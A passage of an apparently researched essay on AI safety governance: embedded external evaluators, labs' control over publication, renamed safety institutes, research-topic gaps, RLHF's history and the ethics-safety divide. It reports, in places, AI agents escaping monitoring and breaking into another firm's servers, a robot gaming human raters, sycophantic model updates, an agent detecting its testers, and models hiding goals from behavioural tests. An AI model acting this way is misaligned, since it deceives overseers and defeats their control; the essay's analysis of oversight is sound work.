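Employees could fill some of the gaps if they felt free to talk. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their personal phones. The dismissals may have made staff less willing to talk to evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

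Embedded assessments are the most direct answer to this problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do after an alert. Questioning a finished model won't reveal those risks. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but that doesn't determine whether its argument is sound.

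METR's first embedded assessment supports the case for letting testers work inside the companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A tester working outside the company could not have looked for most of them. The assessment was small and Anthropic had agreed to it, so it shows only what a skilled tester can find inside a willing company.

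Kalkar and colleagues agree that evaluators need inside information, but worry that labs control how they get it. They warn that embedded assessments may make testing on company terms normal. A lab that invites evaluators in can influence what they examine, how long they have and what counts as good evidence. The field could then appear independent while mostly answering the questions that developers want answered. Some of them belong to evaluation organisations that might gain work from the wider system they propose, but their warning is consistent with the Accenture contract and with OpenAI's weaker version of Altman's promise.

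To limit the company's control, Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators ask for any information they consider relevant and require the developer to explain each refusal. They also point out that inspectors already work on site in American nuclear power, banking and meat production. But the law gives those inspectors the right to be there, and a meat plant cannot choose its inspector or renegotiate the terms after a bad report.

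The disagreement is therefore mainly about who grants the access. A voluntary arrangement can start now and might find dangerous flaws before Congress passes anything, which is a strong reason to begin with it. The danger is that companies will present it as sufficient and resist a legal duty to grant access. Amodei has instead moved towards such a duty. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the legislative proposals he published on 30 November include independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". If Congress adopted the proposals, labs could not withdraw that access.

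Some dependence would remain even then. Evaluators cannot ask for a document they do not know exists, and a small team cannot read everything that thousands of AI agents produce. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Kalkar and colleagues suggest treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not avoid a bad report by withholding material.

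### Permission to publish

A company that cannot influence a tester's conclusions may still be able to keep them private. Testers who expect a company to remove a passage may leave it out of the first draft to avoid an argument.

In September Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the company's consent.

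Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and removed only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. A week later Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

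The right to approve new firms' reports is the more worrying exception, because a new evaluator has less reputation to rely on than an established one and more to gain from being invited again. It may also be more likely to reveal something sensitive by mistake, as Anthropic's explanation implies.

Companies have real secrets to protect, but some of that information also bears on safety. Knowing how much computing power went into a training run, for example, helps rivals, but it also helps outsiders judge how fast a model is likely to improve. These interests conflicted when Anthropic refused to show British MPs the passages missing from METR's report.

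Government testers have less to fear from a company's contract, but their own governments can restrict what they publish, as the White House did with the US institute.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators final control over the text and having them publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first but could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, not findings that were merely unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Readers would then know if something important was missing, but they could not judge whether the developer had a good reason to remove it.

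Kalkar and colleagues would give different readers different versions of the report. The company and the oversight body would receive the full text, a court or regulator could see it when necessary, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Someone outside the company could then check the redactions. But public statements can become bland, and the plan depends on an oversight body with the expertise to notice a bad redaction and the independence to object.

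### Has a tester changed a finding?

Testers' dependence on the companies is well documented. Showing that it altered a finding would require proof that a tester misreported its conclusion, or avoided reaching one, because of pressure from a company. No such case is publicly known among the main government institutes and third-party evaluators as of early December 2026. The redactions in METR's report come closest, but METR still published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

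Testers have also published results that companies would not have chosen. METR and Redwood Research documented OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, and the British institute reported weaknesses in every system it tested. These cases make it unlikely that testers are simply bought or frightened, although a lab can often tolerate the publication of a flaw it has already fixed.

The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because a confidentiality clause that kept a finding out of a report could also stop the evaluator from complaining about it. Subtler effects, such as a tester deciding not to propose an awkward experiment, would leave no trace, because there would be no draft to compare with the final report.

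Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down their questions and methods before they begin and explain any later changes, so that an investigator could see which tests had been dropped. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI labs, which might uncover drafts and correspondence if it covers the labs' dealings with evaluators.

Outsiders may get another opportunity to compare evaluators at Anthropic, where Accenture and METR now both fill that role. If both examined the same safeguards, readers could see whether Accenture, which has closer commercial ties to Anthropic, was consistently more favorable. The comparison would be imperfect because METR has far more experience testing frontier models, so a weaker report from Accenture might reflect a lack of skill.

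## Has joining institutions narrowed what counts as AI safety?

Safety researchers in labs and governments now concentrate on a short list of severe dangers, on tests of what a model does, and on fixes to the model itself. They can miss dangers that nobody asked them to test for, even if they report every result honestly. The preference for tests is most clearly linked to the labs and governments, which need answers quickly. The choice of dangers is harder to attribute to these institutions, because many AI safety researchers already took a narrow view of harm before being hired by them.

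Governments have used the word "safety" in several ways. Tech Policy Press compares the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. The article calls safety a "boundary object", a term from science and technology studies for something that groups can work on together without agreeing on exactly what it is. That vagueness helps a coalition, but an institute with a small staff has to decide which harms to test for.

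### What the new names changed

| When | Change of name | What left the stated remit | What entered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute | Bias | Criminal misuse |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Public safety and individual rights | Assessing foreign AI; opposing foreign regulation |
| May 2026 | The US standards agency's AI Safety Institute Consortium to Artificial Intelligence Consortium | Safety as the organising aim | Innovation and adoption |
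| Autumn 2026 | CAISI to CAISSI | Nothing of substance | Nothing of substance |

The British institute began with a broad remit. The government's 2023 introduction to the institute listed privacy harms, manipulation and biased outputs among the subjects for evaluation, alongside weapons and loss of control. The February 2025 press release that announced its new name said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but that seems inconsistent with dropping bias as a subject.

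Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, count the British renaming as one sign of a retreat from checking for catastrophic risks before release. The institute's record since then doesn't fit that description. Its remit narrowed by losing an everyday harm, but it has kept testing unreleased models, and its directors wrote to the Prime Minister in November 2026 about losing control of AI.

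The US institute's remit changed more. CSIS, a Washington think tank, described its original mission as advancing AI safety in the face of risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce released a strategic vision for the institute based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

A year later, the Trump administration nearly kept the word "Safety" in the institute's new name. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Within days, the administration had dropped "Safety" from the name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, introduced the new centre as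 "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In it, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

The U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to concentrate its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the centre to look for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign rules. The department did not mention individual rights in its statement. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude loss of control, the fear that started the field, because much of the case for it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. But the list of examples is open-ended, so the staff had some room to interpret it.

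Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for an advocacy group, MacKenzie (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*) saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard, saw the emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation". Later evidence supports both views. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with labs to reflect the new instructions, so the change affected the terms of testing as well as the name.

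The next change was only in wording. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* says that the order gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one for the time being, although researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. By 12 October Reuters was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of the order. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same six duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

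Work on safety can also continue after an institution drops the word from its name. The consortium in the table brings together about 280 companies, universities and other organisations to advise NIST. The agency said it had renamed the consortium to reflect "newly expanded goals", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium's six new task groups include one on risks and impacts and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools. This is weak evidence that the work continues, since NIST has never published records of what the consortium did.

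### What company researchers publish

Labs have no official remit to compare, but their papers show which harms they study in public. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. When researchers from several institutions wrote a paper together, each institution received a share of the credit.

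The researchers used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly of models before release, while work on ethics and bias dwindled.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses of AI and to problems that appear once people use it. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table converts their counts into papers per thousand because the universities published more than twice as many papers overall.

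| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their size, the companies published much less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much on factual and coding errors, which paying customers notice. The two groups did equally little work on persuasion and flattery. None of the papers the search found on such behaviour dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

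A keyword search misses papers that use other words. The researchers also left out system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, which include some of their tests for persuasion. One of the companies studied also made the software that sorted the papers. But these problems are unlikely to fully explain a threefold gap on misinformation.

The cause of the narrowing is less certain. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives, since a company that documents harm from its own product may create evidence for lawsuits against it, and the philosophy of existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. If the second explanation is right, safety researchers brought part of the narrowing with them when they joined companies. The study did not follow individual researchers from one employer to another, so it cannot separate the effects of the two causes.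 Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%.

### Why quick decisions favour automated tests

An institute that has to advise on a model before its launch works to someone else's deadline, as other regulatory scientists do. It needs a test it can run within days and repeat on the next model. Automated tests of behaviour suit this purpose because software scores the model's answers to a fixed set of tasks, and anyone with access can run the same tasks again.

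Research with human subjects rarely fits the time and money available. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot makes people worse at their jobs must get ethical approval, recruit participants and observe them for weeks or months, by which time the company may have replaced the model. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites one researcher who said a planned experiment would have cost $300,000 and never happened because a grant fell through. Another put the cost of computational work at less than $1,000 a paper.

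Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them. Among those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical research, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and ten worked on ethical theory. All four groups valued research with people more than they practised it. When the survey asked what held them back, they rated lack of time highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3.

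The survey also asked how useful different methods, such as trying a remedy with real users or building an automated benchmark, would be for studying four risks, which included biased decisions and human extinction. In Bo and colleagues' statistical model, researchers who study AI's social setting rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods for studying a severe harm that is already happening. This advantage was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.33 points smaller for distant harms. Technical researchers therefore had almost no preference for methods involving people (0.09 points) when the danger was severe but distant, such as extinction.

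Some of that indifference is reasonable, because researchers can't run experiments on human extinction. Interviewees also had fair complaints about existing human studies, including poor controls and vague measures of "trust". Other reasons had less to do with evidence. One technical researcher thought qualitative findings might be easier to manipulate than numbers, and another feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as "woman" research.

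The survey is only indirect evidence about labs and institutes, because about 71% of the respondents were academics. Universities evidently put similar pressure on their own researchers. One doctoral student described having to "shoehorn in" social questions because an adviser cared mainly about benchmarks. Labs and governments probably strengthened computer science's existing preference for benchmarks by adding the pressure of launch dates.

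A lab can miss problems when it trusts its measurements over its testers' impressions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI recounted that its automated evaluations had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update despite these testers' concerns.

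### What a clean record cannot prove

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't prove a model has no hidden goals, because a model that hides a goal during testing produces the same record as one that has no such goal. Yet laws and official guidelines increasingly expect evidence that an AI system has no hidden goals and will not escape control. Tests can measure bias reasonably well, and they can show that a dangerous ability is present, as when Anthropic's Mythos completed the British institute's simulated attack on a network.

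Behavioural tests can reveal a hidden goal only if the model sometimes fails to conceal it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If a model with such a goal would always conceal it, passing 100 tests leaves the estimate at 10%. If it would instead give itself away in 5% of tests, independently each time, it would have only a 0.6% chance of passing all 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰), and a clean record would reduce the estimate to below 0.1%. Real tests are not independent, however, because a model that recognises one may recognise the rest. The British institute has already seen an AI agent work out who was testing it.

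Seth and Sankarapu identify three pressures that nevertheless favour behavioural tests: companies want to launch quickly, governments want their national industry to stay competitive, and these tests are easier to run than the alternatives. Once one law accepts such tests as proof, later laws are likely to do the same. They describe this loop as plausible but do not claim to have proved it.

They want laws to limit how much weight regulators give to behavioural evidence, and companies to let evaluators look inside models. One way to look inside is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, more than nine in ten flagged answers would be honest.

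Seth and Sankarapu accept that these techniques are not yet ready to replace behavioural tests. Outside testers usually lack the access to try them, so some of the narrowing in methods comes from what the labs allow testers to see, whatever the testers would prefer.

### From conveying human goals to selling a chatbot

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how a remedy can change once companies adopt it. Engineers had long trained systems by rewarding them with points, but nobody could write a scoring rule for everything people care about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed that a system learn the rule from people.

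The method has three steps, which repeat:

1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and chooses the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score clips so that its scores predict the person's choices.
3. The system practises to earn a higher score, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

If two clips score *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

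They also found a weakness. Because the people choosing between clips rewarded what looked right, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write example answers and rank a model's answers. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A fairly small amount of human labour had made a model much more useful, and OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT. Strauss and colleagues observe that this kind of alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

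Safety gained a good deal from this. Models became better at following instructions and began to refuse many dangerous requests. Researchers could test alignment ideas on systems that millions of people used, which answered the old complaint that they were studying machines that didn't exist. Labs also had a commercial reason to hire safety researchers.

But the question had narrowed. The 2017 paper addressed how people could convey complicated goals to a machine, while a chatbot company mostly needs to know which of two answers a rater prefers. Bo and colleagues point out that the method uses people as a training signal without examining what happens to them. Raters may also prefer flattery. OpenAI's 2025 update gave extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thought had weakened a signal that kept flattery in check.

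The method also fails when people can't tell whether an answer is good, which will happen more often as systems become more capable. OpenAI's Superalignment team was working on that problem when the company dissolved the team in 2024. By Hess's standard, the case counts as a transformation only if a workable version could have kept the original aim. That seems possible, since OpenAI could have kept funding the team while selling its chatbot. The success of chatbots probably also intensified the commercial race that many safety researchers had feared, though companies might have found another way to make language models useful.

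### Remedies outside the model

Engineers who try to make a model safe by improving its training or adding filters treat safety as a property of the model. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and machines around the model. They draw on decades of research into disasters, which found that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed.

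Their AI example is a program that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs accurately and used them as a measure of need. But providers spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because someone had to notice that cost was the wrong measure.

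Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff, records that show who decided what, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for people who persistently look for problems. They think most AI safety research instead looks for technical solutions to organisational problems. They also reject the study of dangers from hypothetical future AI, which narrows the subject in a different way.

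OpenAI's troubles in 2026 support their main point. Its monitoring detected the escaping agents in June, but staff let the test continue, and many of the company's later fixes were organisational, such as deadlines for answering alerts. The US institute has moved in the same direction, and NIST lists its guidance on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and testing. So labs and institutes do consider wider remedies, although OpenAI adopted most of its own only after its agents had broken into another company's servers.

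### Does talk of safety strengthen the industry?

Some critics see a problem beyond the narrow choice of topics. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about AI safety help the industry even when its critics start them. They call safety a "decoy", comparing it to a magician's misdirection. In their view, while people argue about whether a model is safe, a few companies and investors gain control of chips, data centres, energy and money.

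In their account, the decoy also leads researchers and officials to spend their time improving the product. If advanced AI might destroy humanity, the companies that understand it best can present themselves as the ones to prevent disaster, and so justify building more of it. A reputation for safety can also set a company apart from its rivals, as Anthropic's does. Vertesi and colleagues do not claim that anyone planned this, and they think that many decoys come from well-meaning people.

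In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) offer some evidence on how companies use the word. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for terms such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and examined 75 public documents they had found by July 2025. Two researchers developed codes for the themes and wording, and one of them applied the codes to every document.

The companies said they shared responsibility for safety with users, governments and civil society, but were much vaguer about who would be accountable for actual harm. They also presented safety as a never-ending process. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". This is true, but it also excuses releasing a product before anyone fully understands it. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google recommended caution about changing liability law.

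De and colleagues show that safety language can protect a company's freedom to act. They did not study whether readers believed that language or whether it changed any law. Their conclusion also depends on interpretation, and another analyst might regard an admission of uncertainty as honesty.

The decoy thesis is even harder to test. Vertesi and colleagues also count calls for regulation and efforts to consult the public as ways of being drawn into the industry's project, so almost any criticism that does not address ownership and finance would confirm the thesis. They give examples and draw on earlier sociology, but they do not measure whether attention to safety reduced attention to corporate power.

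Some events since 2025 count against the strong version of the thesis, that talk of safety reliably helps the industry. An American administration that wanted its AI industry to grow removed "Safety" from the institute's name and presented this as a relief for innovators. It would have had little reason to do so if it believed the thesis. Fears about safety also contributed to costly pauses at OpenAI and to laws that require labs to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. A weaker version still holds, that companies can turn the same fears to their advantage, for instance by supporting rules under which they would choose their own assessors.

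The British institute's research on persuasion is evidence against both the decoy thesis and the simpler claim that institutions only narrow the field. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and several universities, reports a study in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The techniques that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Although the institute had put "Security" in its name, this was research with human subjects on a harm to public debate. Few universities could have paid for an experiment of that size on their own.

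The US institute has also kept some interest in how people use AI. NIST is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on the institute's draft guidance about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability people gain from an AI system. Uplift studies often compare people who have AI help with people who don't. Two of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed said that many researchers favour such studies. Bo and colleagues see this as part of a wider preference for quantitative methods.

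A narrow remit can also be a sensible choice. An institute with a few dozen staff would do poor work if it tried to cover hiring bias, copyright, medical advice and biological weapons at once. Concentrating on cyberattacks helped the British institute publish its findings on Mythos in time for security experts to use them. But outsiders can't use even focused research if officials keep the results private. The US institute had a narrower remit than the British one, and the Associated Press reported that by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research.

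The case for focus also depends on someone else studying the harms an institute drops. Universities are the obvious candidates, and they have done more research than the companies on medicine and misinformation. But the companies hold the records that would show how chatbots affect users, and seldom share them. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved outside researchers access to privacy-protected data, with legal protection for both sides, so that the researchers could study those harms directly.

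## Who has been left outside?

Safety researchers in labs and institutes have more say over frontier AI than four other groups: researchers who study AI's present harms, safety advocates who refuse to work for labs, people who have left labs, and the academics and governments that cannot see new models before release. The insiders' success explains only part of this difference. It helped set the British government's priorities in 2023, and evidence of dangerous capabilities has given companies a reason to show new models to fewer people. But the split between safety research and research on present harms predates that success, and the labs' contracts and secrecy mainly protect their business.

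### The objections to Bletchley

Researchers in AI ethics study harms from systems already in use, such as unfair decisions about welfare, credit or policing, and many civil society groups campaign on the same subjects. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government focused instead on "frontier" risks, meaning possible catastrophes from the most advanced models.

A week later, Marsh set out the objections in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. The main complaint was that people already harmed by technology had little power to protect themselves, and that a summit could have given them attention. Marsh's examples included Kenyan workers who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic content for ChatGPT, and residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre threatened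 to worsen drought.

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, had defended the summit's focus by saying that nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. Marsh replied that many well-funded organisations, often with ties to technology companies, were already doing so. Technology companies had spent €113 million lobbying the EU in the previous year, while the European AI & Society Fund, one of the main funders of civil society groups working on AI, spent about €2 million a year. These figures probably exaggerate the gap in spending on AI policy, since the companies also lobbied on other subjects and the groups had other funders.

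Marsh thought the companies' agreement to government testing could be useful, and did not want governments to ignore speculative dangers. But in Marsh's view, tests limited to frontier risks would miss a product's effects on workers, the environment and the people whose data went into it. Marsh wanted the new institutes to hire staff for this wider work and to involve the public, for example through citizens' assemblies.

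The summit included non-governmental organisations, so these critics lacked influence over the agenda more than they lacked invitations. One organisation's essay is limited evidence even of that. The UK institute's record is better evidence, because ministers included bias in its remit and then dropped the subject in February 2025.

The insiders probably drew some attention away from ethics researchers in 2023. The heads of three labs had told Rishi Sunak how fast AI was advancing, and he built a summit and an institute around the dangers they described. Their success does less to explain why bias was later dropped from the institute's work. There is no public sign that the institute's scientists asked for that change, and in the US the Trump administration removed individual rights from the American institute's remit.

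### Two fields that rarely discuss each other

The division also appears in the research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, all from before 10 July 2025. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, which both began in 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the study adds work from 35 labs and individual authors, including preprints, to an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers.

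An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. The first measured how much the paper discussed the other field's positions, and the second measured how much it combined the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, and the combinations of high and low scores gave four categories.

| Category | Discusses the other field's positions | Combines the two fields' concerns | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
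|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | No | Yes | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation | Yes | No | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to challenge the other field. Some argued, for example, that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works better than it often does.

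Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's classifications themselves. Their agreement with it was initially mediocre, at 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62 but made the check less independent. Errors could easily have moved papers among the three small categories, but are unlikely to have created the large one, since the number of papers outside it only fell from 172 to 163.

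AI safety and AI ethics have more in common than their lack of communication suggests. One of the researchers sorted the papers by subject and found that both fields study unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. They often ask different questions about the same problem. For example, when a system is given data unlike its training data, safety researchers ask whether it will perform worse, while ethics researchers ask whether it will become less fair.

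The two fields overlap most directly on human values. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Such papers might discuss whose preferences a model should learn when a safety method trains it on people's preferences. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust against attack, but none of the bridging papers did.

A paper that doesn't mention the other field isn't necessarily excluding it. A paper on biased face recognition, for example, has little reason to discuss runaway AI. The study also doesn't compare the 95% figure with one for another pair of neighbouring fields, so it can't show whether 95% is unusual. Safety researchers mentioned the other field more often than they were mentioned by it, so the results don't suggest that they were the ones who refused to listen. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, one of whom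 also works at Google DeepMind, leave it to researchers who do fieldwork to study the role of money and institutions.

The dates make it unlikely that the move into labs and governments caused the split between safety and ethics researchers. By 2018, ethics researchers had two conferences of their own while safety researchers had only workshops, so ethics was the better established field in universities. Afterwards, the labs and the new institutes gave money, jobs and access to models to one side, the safety researchers.

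### Advocates who refuse to join labs

Some people who share the insiders' fears think that nobody should work for a frontier lab. The author of *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, always answers "No" to engineers who ask about it. The argument goes as follows:

1. A lab's main product is research that makes AI more capable.
2. No lab has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people.
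3. Faster progress therefore brings disaster closer.
4. Doing only safety work does not avoid the problem, because a lab will use that work to improve its products or to justify carrying on.

The essay's main example of the last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The author adds that company pressure distorts what employees think and say, often without their noticing.

The essay also argues against joining a lab in order to raise the alarm. Labs keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, and a newcomer is unlikely to outrank them. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, because a company that can't fire them can still move them to other work. There may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so an employee may wait too long for better evidence.

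Researchers who joined the labs often agree with those outside about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). His colleague Samuel Marks said companies keep building AI anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. That fear is an argument for having the most careful people build the technology first, if someone will build it regardless.

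Defenders of lab jobs also make smaller claims. They say worried employees can watch what the company does, record their objections in writing, and perhaps get the engineers around them to take the danger more seriously. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose job board sent many people to the labs, is now fairly cautious. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* gives the verdict "it's complicated": a lab job may be the most useful option for some people, but some roles might be extremely harmful, and anyone who takes a lab job should be willing to leave.

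The events of 2026 gave some support to both sides. OpenAI's safety tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's view that the struggle to steer labs from inside "was already played, and the incentives won". But OpenAI released a successor seven weeks later, and most of the company's longer interruptions followed accidents. The dispute depends on what the labs would have done without their safety staff. Joining helps if the labs would have moved just as fast with less care, but it may have done harm if safety staff made the products more useful and the companies more respectable.

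These advocates have excluded themselves, and I know of no evidence that labs turn them away for their opinions.

 

People who refuse to join the labs give up access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and high pay. The insiders' success has increased this loss by drawing more of the field's work into the labs. Some other routes remain open. The essay recommends jobs at the British institute, at NIST and at evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, although most of these also need the labs' cooperation. The AIDS movement divided similarly between people who joined the experts' meetings and people who stayed outside, but activists on both sides wanted the research to continue.

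### Protest and calls for a pause

Other advocates have tried to stop or slow the labs through public pressure. In March 2023, Elon Musk and many people working in AI signed an open letter seeking a pause in its development. Two months later, hundreds of business leaders and academics signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, about the risk of extinction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The campaign group PauseAI has held street protests to demand a pause.

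A later open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, so the groups of campaigners and insiders already overlapped.

It blurred further in July 2026, when lab employees petitioned the US government to help pace AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They asked for a means of slowing development, a weaker demand than an immediate pause. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, planning a bill to pause development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026).

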